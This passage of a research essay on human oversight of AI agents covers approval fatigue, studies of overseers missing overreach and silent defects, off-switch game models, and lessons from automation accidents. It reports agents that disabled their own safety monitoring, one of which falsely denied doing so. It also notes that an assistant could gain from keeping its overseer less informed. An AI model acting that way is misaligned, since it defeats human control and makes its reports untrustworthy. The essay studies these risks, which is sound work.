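Coding agents have made approval a routine part of many people's work. By default, Claude Code asked before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026, the figure was 97%. Anthropic calls the problem approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By the same month, 62% of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off.

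The company's experiment with paid testers, who stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, also gives some evidence of fatigue within a session. Testers stopped about 17% of the commands that came early, already a very low rate, and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may reflect differences between testers, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

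One explanation is that the prompts lack the information people need to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. The user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the user approved a prompt that was too uninformative to judge, with some reports counted under both. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in that file. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they show how approval fails but not how often.

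Sometimes an overseer can't judge an action from the prompt, however carefully they read it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. The text of Grigorev's "terraform destroy" command, for instance, didn't show which state file it would act on. Older research on app permissions and consent dialogs found that few people read or understand such screens.

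Uninformative prompts don't explain most of the testers' misses, though, because the danger was usually recognisable from what was available at the time. Anthropic ran its automated check on the same commands, and it blocked 89% of them, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only 6 that the check allowed. The programmer Simon Willison points out that the check still missed 11%, but he agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour.

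Experienced users let the agent run without asking for approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more. In usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent run this way in about 20% of sessions, as reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, gives interruption rates of 5% of turns for new users and about 9% for experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

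That reading is plausible and suggests that experienced users have not simply given up. But on this reading, they have moved from a job in which the agent waits for them to one in which they must notice a rare problem in time, which people also do badly. It is also unclear what the interruptions achieve, since a person may interrupt to prevent damage or to add a forgotten detail. An agent that works longer in each turn gives them more chances to do either.

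### When people do say no

People can be much better at refusing. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

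One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They spent 142 seconds in total, or roughly eight seconds per decision.

Some approvals of overreach were not mistakes in the ordinary sense. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Without that item, the group blocked about 68% of overreach. Yan distinguishes whether the task called for an action from whether the person wanted it, and notes that the two can conflict.

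The remaining participants saw fewer prompts, because either a model or their own standing rules settled some decisions for them. Both groups were more lenient than the first, which approved 40% of the overreach it was asked about. The group with the model approved 46%, and the group with standing rules 67%. If people approved too much simply because they saw too many prompts, these two groups should have been stricter. The comparison with the standing-rules group is imperfect, since people's own rules determined what they saw, and eighteen prompts are too few to tire anyone much. Still, the result suggests that reducing the number of prompts will not by itself make people read the rest.

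Yan's participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, probably for at least two reasons. They were given a plain description of what each action would do, whereas the testers had to interpret a command. And more than a third of the actions were overreach, while the testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. People miss more targets in visual search when targets are rare, and the same may well be true of bad proposals. If so, Yan's 60% probably overestimates how well people would do with an agent that seldom oversteps.

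### Code that passes its tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found that people can check quite actively and still approve bad work, so a high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that people aren't checking. The researchers gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python a coding agent and six short programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, contained a defect that made the supplied tests fail on two, and contained a silent defect on the other two, which broke a stated requirement but passed the tests. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

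Accepting a silent defect is an error of omission, because a passed test is like an alarm that stays quiet. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In the other 43 cases they handed over faulty code, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence that it met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
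|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more by other routes, such as reading and editing the code directly.)

Participants did no extra checking in only six cases. In the largest group of cases, they reran the example they already had or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's billing function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five other cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect but didn't see what it meant, like the people in Parasuraman and Manzey's review who looked at the right reading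 and still followed the machine.

Fatigue is therefore only part of the problem. These participants also needed to know what could go wrong, so the more skilled programmers did better. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

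After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, but their confidence hardly changed. A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short while. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. One person had told the researchers in an earlier interview, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The 1 of 11 figure is consistent with that, but it comes from six people, so it is only a hint.

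The 39% could be too high or too low as an estimate for real work. A third of the tasks had silent defects, and the feedback told people that they had missed some, which should have made them suspicious. But nothing depended on the code, and one participant said the stakes felt too low to justify more effort. Dissanayake and colleagues also found that the rate varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the average depends heavily on which defects they planted.

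### When it makes sense not to look

That participant had a point, because checking takes time, and a person who checks everything an agent does gains little from having one. In *Attention and Complacency*, Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued, against the research on complacency, that an ideal monitor with several things to watch would look at a reliable system only occasionally and would therefore miss some of its failures. To prove that someone was complacent, a researcher has to show that the person checked less often than would have been best, not just that they missed a failure.

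Suppose that reading a command carefully takes 30 seconds, that a bad command takes ten hours to repair, and that a careful reader catches 80% of bad commands. Leaving false alarms aside, reading saves time on average only if more than about one command in 960 is bad. A developer whose agent does better than that is right to approve commands without reading them. But if the damage would take 1,000 hours to repair, reading is worthwhile even if only one command in 96,000 is bad. Approving commands unread can therefore be reckless on a live database even if it is sensible in a test folder.

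There is some evidence that people review proposals more carefully when more is at stake. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan determines a lot of later work, so it deserves more attention. However, people may mostly be rejecting plans they dislike, which is weak evidence that they would catch a dangerous one.

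The defence is weaker for Skitka's students. Relying on the aid instead of watching the gauges could have freed attention for their demanding joystick task. But they tracked the target no better than students without the aid, and they rated the work as equally difficult.

An overseer also can't easily tell when they are in the safe case. The calculation requires knowing what share of the agent's proposals are harmful, which is hard to learn by approving them without reading. Past success is some guide, but an agent can behave well for months in one setting and then get different permissions or a different task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, because people may be approving out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

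The 93% acceptance rate alone can't show that human review isn't working, although *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, treats it as an admission of that. If 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful, an overseer who stops all 10 and wrongly stops 290 good ones approves 97%, and so does an overseer who lets all 10 through and wrongly stops 300. For the same reason, the rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users had grown careless or that the agent had improved.

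To tell these overseers apart, researchers need the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, so they have to know which proposals were harmful. Four of the studies compare as follows:

| Study | Share of bad items | Bad items stopped | Good items wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, wrong instructions | 6% | 35% | About 6%, including slips |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 60% | 6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | 33% | 39% | – |
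| Anthropic's paid testers | One per session | 13.6% | – |

In the earlier off-switch game example, where 1% of actions were harmful, the robot deferred only if the hit rate was more than 9.9 times the false-alarm rate. It would just about defer to Yan's participants, whose ratio is about 10, but would act alone with Skitka's students, whose ratio is about 6. Both results optimistically assume that people would keep up the same rates when only 1% of proposals were bad.

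A fair test of whether people rely too much on the machine would also vary the stakes and record how long they spend on each request, to see whether they look harder when a mistake would do more damage. It would have other people judge the same requests with their full attention. If those people also miss the harmful requests, the prompt lacks the necessary information, and the overseer's inattention is not to blame.

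Most of this is easier in a laboratory than in people's own projects, where the stakes are real. Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Among those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This shows that such actions get past real users, but the share that users catch can't be calculated without also counting the harmful actions they refused.

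## Knowing what the system is doing

Someone who reads every request carefully can still approve a harmful one if the request leaves out information they need. This can't happen in the original off-switch game, because the human knows exactly what the robot's action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* keeps the rules of that game but gives the human and the AI assistant different information, so both may be unsure whether an action is good.

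### Two halves of the picture

In the paper's main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has obtained some code for the job, which is either legacy code written for version 1.0 or modern code written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following to both of them:

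| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the old system, while legacy code on the new system just fails to delete anything.

Suppose the assistant always asks first. A person with version 1.0 doesn't know whether the code is worth 3 or −5. The average is −1, so they refuse. A person with version 2.0 expects 2 on average, so they agree. The code runs only in the bottom row, so the average payoff over the four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

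The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person answers as before, so the code now runs in every case except the crash. The average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the best the pair can do without exchanging messages. The whole gain comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which the person would have refused.

This person is perfectly rational and meets the formal vigilance condition, which requires only that they make the best decision given what they know. But if the assistant always asks, the person stops one of the two harmful cases and one of the two good ones. Their hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 50%, the same as a coin toss. Their decisions lead to better outcomes than a coin toss would only because they stop the crash and let through the most valuable case.

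Proposition 4.3 covers the two extremes, in which one player's observation is redundant, meaning it adds nothing about the state of the world to what the other player has observed. There is a best plan in which the assistant always waits for the human if the assistant's observation is redundant, and one in which the assistant never waits if the human's is. Neither player has to know everything for these results to hold.

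The original off-switch game is at the first extreme, because the robot knows nothing that the human doesn't. The second extreme is more worrying, because a very capable AI system might take in far more than its overseer, and people would most want a working off switch for such a system. Most real cases probably fall between the two, because people usually know something about their own wishes that the system doesn't.

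The second half of the proposition also depends on both players wanting the same thing. An assistant with a faulty goal could do harm by acting alone even if it knew more than its overseer, so an overseer who knows less may still be a useful check on it.

### When the human learns more

One might expect the assistant to ask more often if the human were better informed. Proposition 4.9 proves that it may ask less. The example adds a third version of the operating system, 1.1, and has two types of code, A and B. All six combinations are equally likely:

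| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the person can see only the first digit of the version number, so they can't tell 1.0 from 1.1. They refuse whenever they see a 1, because the four cases in those rows add up to −3. The best plan is for the assistant to ask every time, which is worth 6/6 = 1 on average.

If the person can instead see the full version number, they refuse on 1.0 and agree on 1.1. Those answers are right for type B code and wrong for type A, so the assistant asks about type B but runs type A without asking. This avoids only the −5 case and averages 8/6, or 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the assistant asked every time.

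The person's new information improves their answers about one type of code and worsens them about the other, so the assistant stops asking about the type where they got worse. The pair still gain overall, and a further theorem shows that better information never lowers the best payoff they can reach together. Less deference is good for the person here if the payoff includes everything they care about. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* warns that it often won't, because most ways of writing down a payoff can't express all of a person's preferences.

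Other obvious remedies can backfire too. Giving the assistant less information can make it defer less. So can letting it send the human messages: in one constructed example, a single extra message takes the assistant from always waiting to almost never waiting. (If it can report everything it has observed, there is again a best plan in which it always waits.)

In the file-deletion example, the assistant asks only when the code is modern, so the person can infer from the question that the code is modern. A real person might not make that inference. The paper also models people who ignore what the assistant's question implies, and finds that giving them more information can lower the payoff. An assistant could then have an incentive to keep such an overseer less informed.

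These results assume that the human is rational, asking carries no penalty and the game lasts one round. The constructed examples prove that such effects are possible, but the paper leaves open how often they arise in practice. Both players also know the structure of the game, including which kinds of code exist and how likely each is. So the human knows exactly what information they lack, which real overseers often don't.

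A small extension of the first example, which isn't in the paper, illustrates how much this matters. Suppose the person is wrongly certain that the code is always legacy code. They now agree on version 1.0 and refuse on version 2.0, with these average payoffs:

| What the person believes | Assistant always asks | Assistant asks only about modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy and modern code are equally likely | 1 | 1.75 |
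| The code is certainly legacy | −0.5 | −0.75 |

Running everything without asking would be worth 0.5. The assistant should therefore consult the uninformed person, but the misinformed person is worse than no overseer. Asking the misinformed person only about modern code is even worse, because those are the cases where the false belief does damage.

### Losing track of the mode

Pilots have long had false beliefs of this kind about their autopilots. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how pilots use the flight management system, a computer that can fly an airliner along a programmed route from take-off to landing. The system gives pilots at least five ways to change altitude, each with its own rules for what the aircraft does next.

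Earlier research on mode errors mostly studied devices such as word processors, which changed mode only when the user told them to. The flight management system also changes mode by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or when a pilot's instruction would be unsafe. Pilots can therefore be wrong about the mode without pressing anything, and their mistake may be a failure to intervene.

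The same input can also have different effects at different times. Sarter and Woods describe a crash at Bangalore in which the aircraft had entered a mode called "open descent", which idled the engines and ignored the altitude limits the crew had programmed. A pilot could enter this mode by selecting a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot didn't realise the aircraft was that close. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact.

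To test how well pilots understood the system, they had 20 airline pilots fly an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen of them had flown with such a system on regular routes, for about 1,000 hours on average, and the other six were finishing their training. Most had no difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. They did much worse when they had to predict the system's behaviour or get out of a mode:

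- Only five expected both of the main mode indications that appear during take-off.
- Only five knew at what altitude the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available.
- Only three could name all three ways of leaving the automatic approach mode. Six thought that pressing the approach button again would do it, which it wouldn't.

Late in the flight, the researchers also cut off the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display, because the only sign was that some symbols had disappeared. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

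Sarter and Woods designed the flight around known trouble spots, so these figures don't measure how often pilots get confused on an ordinary trip. But they show that people can operate a system successfully for hundreds of hours and still have large gaps in their knowledge of it. Routine use seldom exposes these gaps, so someone who has run a coding agent for months without trouble may have similar ones.

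### Seventeen miles off course

In June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot followed a programmed route using GPS positions. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes into the voyage. The GPS receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading without accounting for wind or current.

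The autopilot could not detect the change and kept steering by the estimates. The ship drifted 17 nautical miles off its route over about 34 hours before running aground near Nantucket. Nobody was hurt, but the accident cost about $7 million in damage and lost revenue.

The receiver did signal its new mode with a one-second chirp, and from then on its small screen showed "DR" for dead reckoning and "SOL", which meant that it had no valid satellite position. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the bridge, and nobody had connected its external alarm. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) adds that the display on the main console did not visibly change.

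The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, as the master had told them to. But they copied it from the GPS receiver and apparently overlooked the letters on the same screen, though they all knew what the letters meant. A separate radio navigation system on the bridge gave the correct position after the grounding, and the NTSB concluded that the officers should have been checking the GPS against it.

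Their false belief about the ship's position also affected how they interpreted other evidence. The chief officer saw an object on the radar where he expected a buoy and took it for the buoy, though sun glare kept him from confirming it by eye. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master he had, partly because the GPS showed the ship on course. Lookouts reported red lights that ships on the correct route don't normally see, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged both reports but took no action.

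Two alarms that might have helped did not sound. One compared the GPS position with the autopilot's dead reckoning, and the two agreed once the GPS was also using dead reckoning. The other should have sounded when there was less than three metres of water under the ship, but someone had left it at the zero setting used in port. Set to three metres, it might have warned the crew up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

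The autopilot never resisted control. The crew had a working off switch for the whole voyage but, as far as they knew, no reason to use it. The second officer switched the autopilot off minutes before the grounding, when the ship suddenly veered. The NTSB blamed the crew's overreliance on the automation and the second officer's failure to act on the signs, but also poor training and the system's design.

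### Out of the loop

The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* failed at the first level because they didn't notice the letters on the screen. Many of the pilots in the simulator could read their displays but failed at the third level, because they couldn't predict what the aircraft would do.

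An overseer deciding whether to stop a system needs the third level, because the decision depends on what the system will do if it continues. A log of an agent's commands gives the overseer facts to perceive, but they still have to work out what the commands do together and what they will lead to. This is harder for someone who has only been watching.

Endsley and Kiris tested this in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995). They had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommended or made the decisions, and then made the program fail. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much control people kept made a large difference. The researchers thought the most likely cause was a shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

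If that is right, better displays alone won't solve the problem. An overseer might have every relevant fact on the screen and still understand the situation less well than someone who had been doing the work.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge explained in 1983 why people tend to do badly at supervising automation. The argument starts with designers who consider the operator unreliable and try to automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. Typically the operator has to watch the system and take over when it fails.

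Taking over requires skill, and people lose skills that they don't use. An experienced operator can bring an industrial process to a new level smoothly, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may have become a novice again. But operators have to take over mainly when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

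Knowledge also fades without use. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge observed that many people monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand and still relied on those skills, which later generations would never have developed.

The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing, and learning this takes time. Operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system doesn't get that time, so they have to act on very little information.

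Bainbridge argued that even monitoring is hard, because people can't watch for rare faults for long. The system therefore needs alarms, and someone has to notice when an alarm isn't working. Plants often made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". The officers of the *Royal Majesty* did almost exactly this twelve years later.

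The last step applies most directly to AI. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for a person to monitor a computer that makes decisions because it makes them better than a person can. The person can't check each decision as it happens. They can at most judge whether the results look acceptable, and if human judgement wasn't good enough for the task, it is unclear how they would know.

The paper suggests some practical remedies. Operators could control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. Automatic systems should fail obviously instead of hiding a developing fault by compensating for it. If a person has to monitor the computer's decisions, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. Doing this with AI agents would give up some of the speed that makes them attractive.

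*Ironies of Automation* is mainly an argument and a review, so it doesn't establish how fast skills decay or how much practice would preserve them. The problem may be smaller for an overseer who still does similar work by hand. A programmer who writes some code every day and supervises an agent for the rest is in a better position than one who has only ever supervised.

### The same ironies with AI

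Forty years later, Endsley (2023) argued in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that all these problems apply to AI and that AI adds new ones. Endsley's "automation conundrum" is that the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know and be able to take over. Complacency is only part of the problem, because a more capable system also handles longer stretches of work that its overseer never sees.

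The first of the five ironies in the paper, that AI is still not very intelligent, has aged badly. The other four would survive a very capable system and may even get worse with one:

- The more adaptive a system is, the harder it is to understand. Machine learning leaves no readable rules, and an update can make what an overseer has learned about the system out of date.
- The more capable it is, the worse people are at compensating for its weaknesses, because they don't realise when they have lost track.
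- The more opaque it is, the harder it is to find its biases. Its recommendations also influence the person who is supposed to correct them.
- The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is to tell how far to trust it. A fluent answer can hide an old source or conflicting data.

The second of these undermines the defence that a sensible overseer who felt unsure would stop the system and check. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own situation awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures of it. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46% thought Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported more complacency. Both can be true, because a driver who doesn't have to steer can look around more at some times and pay less attention at others. But a person who can't tell which state they are in won't know when to check.

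Endsley recommends that an AI system show its overseers what it perceives, how it interprets that information, what mode it is in, what it plans to do next and how well it can handle the current situation. Two meta-analyses found that this kind of transparency improves situation awareness and reduces the out-of-the-loop problem. Long explanations are less useful when overseers have to decide quickly, since they may not have time to read them.

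This advice is compatible with the results of the partially observable game. Giving the human more information can make the agent in that game ask less often, but it never makes a pair who coordinate well do worse. Designers should therefore judge a better display by the decisions people make with it, and shouldn't expect it to make the agent more deferential.

### Agents that change their own mode

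A coding agent also has modes, which depend on whether it needs permission to act, whether it is connected to a test copy or the live system, and whether a monitoring program is checking its work. A command that is harmless in one mode can be disastrous in another. The agent can also change some of these conditions while it works, as Grigorev's did when it replaced the state file.

In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be a benign kind of over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

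Anyone who didn't know that the monitoring had been weakened would misread the absence of alerts. It would be much weaker evidence that the agent is behaving well than it was when the monitoring was at full strength, but the screen would look the same. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* were likewise reassured by the silence of an alarm that could no longer detect the fault.

The false denial makes the problem worse than it was on the ship. The GPS receiver did display its true mode, although the letters were too easy to miss. An overseer who asks an agent whether its monitoring is still on may get a clear but false answer. These agents also fell short of corrigibility as Soares and colleagues define it, which includes repairing broken safety measures or at least reporting that they are broken, though they might still have stopped at once if told to.

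After the grounding, the NTSB recommended that ships compare several independent position receivers, and that critical alarms keep sounding until someone responds. The equivalent for an agent would be a record of its permissions and monitoring that the agent can't alter, with an alert that stays on the overseer's screen until they deal with it. Asking the agent can't replace this record, just as the officers couldn't test the GPS by plotting its own positions on a chart.

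### Whether stopping is easier than taking over

Much of this research concerns people who have to take over a task, such as landing an aircraft or finishing code. One can object that an overseer with an off switch has a simpler job, because they only need to stop the machine and can then take as long as they like to find out what went wrong.

The objection is right about many systems. If an agent is searching documents or drafting a report, stopping it only loses a little work. The overseer can then stop it on a vague suspicion, and lost skills hardly matter. Bainbridge accepted this for industrial plants, and wrote that when shutdown is simple and cheap, the straightforward solution is to make it automatic.

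Even then, the overseer has to know when to stop the system. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* could have switched off the autopilot with one action, but they didn't know they needed to. The person in the file-deletion game only has to say no, but likewise doesn't know enough to tell when they should.

Abruptly shutting down a system can also do harm, as Soares and colleagues and Carey and Everitt both note. This is why Carey and Everitt's proof needs caution as a separate condition. Bainbridge gives the example of an aircraft in flight, which someone must stabilise rather than shut down. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may be a milder case, since it could leave the records split between two systems.

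Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an agent has started something that will do 2 units of damage if it continues. Stopping it does no damage if it is between jobs, but 6 units if it is in the middle of a database move, and the two cases are equally likely. An overseer who knows which case they are in stops the agent in the first and lets it finish in the second, so the average damage is 1 unit. An overseer who knows only the odds expects a stop to do 3 units of damage, so they always let the agent continue, and the average is 2 units.

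Stopping can require technical knowledge too. Sarter and Woods asked their 20 pilots how they would abort a take-off at 40 knots. Sixteen said they would pull back the throttle levers, reverse the engines and brake. But at that speed the automatic throttle system is still driving the engines to take-off power, and it will push the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. When the researchers asked directly about disconnecting it, three of the 16 realised they had left out that step, and two more said they would hold the levers back by hand just in case.

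These pilots were answering a question, and in a real emergency they might feel the levers move and react. Still, most of them, though trained, described a stopping procedure that would not have reliably stopped the machine, because they had forgotten or never understood what mode it would be in.

Switching off one part of a system may also force a person to take over. In July 2006, the cruise ship *Crown Princess* was about an hour out of Port Canaveral, Florida, when its automatic steering began a turn that the second officer thought was too fast. According to the NTSB's *Heeling Accident on M/V Crown Princess* (2008), the officer switched to manual steering and turned the wheel first in the direction of the turn and then back and forth. The ship leaned about 24 degrees, injuring 298 people, 14 of them seriously.

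The NTSB named the officer's wheel commands as the probable cause. It also blamed the captain and his deputy for choosing unsuitable settings for the automatic system and leaving the bridge before the ship's heading was steady, and it criticised the crew's training. The officer's first step, switching off the automatic steering, was easy. But a ship at speed still needs someone to steer it, and the officer had to take over in the middle of a turn.

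How much an overseer needs to know therefore depends on what happens after the stop and how soon the stop has to come. Bainbridge thought a person could shut a process down by hand if it could safely be left for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. For somewhat faster failures, a well-practised response might give them more time. If a failure takes only seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

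Designers can reduce what the overseer has to know by making the agent safer to stop. The agent could finish or undo its current step before it halts, so that a person can stop it without first finding out how far it has got. But this takes time and relies on the agent to carry out the procedure correctly, so it is a poor way to stop an agent that has started to misbehave. The overseer therefore also needs a way to halt the agent immediately, and has to know which method to use.

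## Which safety papers use human-factors research

Most of the best-known papers on shutdown mechanisms make little or no use of research on how people notice problems, approve proposals and keep track of a machine, although most of that research is older than the shutdown problem. Bainbridge published her argument about automation in 1983, and the experiment in which students followed a faulty aid dates from 1999. Soares and colleagues published *Corrigibility* in 2015.

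### What the papers cite

None of the eight references that Soares and colleagues list concerns how people supervise machines. Five are about the behaviour and risks of advanced AI, and two are about decision theory. The other reports an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, but unexpectedly turned the tracks on a circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

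"The Off-Switch Game" by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has 13 references, none of them to human-factors research. It draws on economics instead, comparing the human and the robot to a company and an employee, where the company has to set wages so that the employee acts in its interest.

Sheridan and Parasuraman's older rule, which has separate rates for misses and false alarms, would have been a more realistic starting point for the off-switch game than errors that depend only on the stakes. Wängberg and colleagues made much the same correction a year after the game appeared.

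*The Oversight Game* cites no human-factors research, even though its subject is human attention. It starts from two ways people could lose control of an AI system that isn't resisting them, both taken from the International AI Safety Report of 2025. People may trust the system too much, which human-factors researchers call complacency, or its decisions may become too complex or numerous for them to oversee. In the experiment with language models, a second language model plays the human, and the paper leaves tests with real overseers to future work.

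The main text of Carey and Everitt's paper also cites no human-factors research, although vigilance is central to the paper. They suggest several ways to keep the human vigilant. AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan, or the agent could learn to spell out the consequences of what it proposes. Other methods could remove the agent's incentive to lie, or detect lies by examining its internal workings. All of these improve the human's information, but they would do little for a person who has the right information and doesn't look at it, like the students who followed the aid while the correct reading was on the same screen.

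In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that human biases and limited knowledge are a safety problem for methods that train AI systems on people's answers, because these methods depend on how well people answer. They proposed experiments in which people play every part, such as two debaters and a judge, so that researchers could study how people perform before AI systems were good enough to take part. The overseer in these experiments judges arguments, so the proposal is more relevant to approval than to watching for rare failures.

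*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) builds directly on Bainbridge, Endsley and Parasuraman. But it does not cite Soares and colleagues, the off-switch game, or Orseau and Armstrong's work on interruptions, so the neglect between human-factors and corrigibility research is mutual.

### Five grades

A missing citation doesn't make a theorem wrong, and a paper can represent people sensibly without citing anyone. A fairer comparison looks first at how each work treats human error:

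1. Human error is absent.
2. Human error is random noise.
3. Human error has structure, meaning that it has causes such as missing information, deception or bias.
4. The work draws on human-factors findings.
5. The researchers test people.

The first three grades describe only how a work represents the overseer, not what it cites. The table covers only selected works and leaves out papers that are mainly about control protocols.

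| Work | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues | 1 | The programmers are only a probability that someone presses the button |
| Orseau and Armstrong | 1 | The results hold for any pattern of interruptions, sensible or not |
| *The Veto Variable* | 1 | An override threatens the agent's goal whether or not the human is right |
| *The Oversight Game* | 1 | Attention has a price, but in the experiments an overseer who pays it always recognises danger |
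| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | 2 | Errors are random and become rarer as the stakes rise |
| Milli and colleagues | 2 | Orders are a noisy signal of what the human wants |
| Nayebi | 2 | The human may choose rationally only part of the time, though the proof of benefit rules out missed harm |
| Carey and Everitt | 3 | The agent can cause a lapse by deceiving the human or withholding information, though the main guarantee allows no lapses |
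| *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* | 3 | A rational human makes predictable mistakes because of what they can't see |
| Irving and Askell | 3 | Biases are something to measure, and the paper proposes experiments |
| Kahn and colleagues | 4 | They apply research on automation bias to AI |
| Mitchell and colleagues | 4 | Their argument rests on decades of research on automation |
| Saunders and colleagues | 5 | Two of the researchers oversee an agent, and the team measures their time and finds their mistakes |
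| Yan | 5 | 113 people supervise a simulated assistant |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 5 | 36 people check an agent's code |

Some of these grades are debatable. For instance, the overseer in the gridworld experiment in *The Oversight Game* always recognises danger but can only pick a safe action at random, which is a limitation but not a failure to notice danger.

A low grade matters more for a paper about when people should pay attention than for a proof that holds for any overseer, because leaving out human error doesn't weaken such a proof.

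No work in this selection uses measured human error in a proof. All the works that prove theorems are in the first three grades. The evidence about people is in grades 4 and 5, where the works prove nothing about whether an agent will accept shutdown.

Papers in grade 3 also idealise people where a proof requires it. Carey and Everitt's proof of benefit assumes there are no missed shutdowns. They also give conditions under which an agent that learns what the human wants, as in the off-switch game, shuts down whenever it should. One condition is that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown. An overseer who never missed a shutdown and never requested an unnecessary one would be close to ideal.

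### Overseeing wears down the overseer

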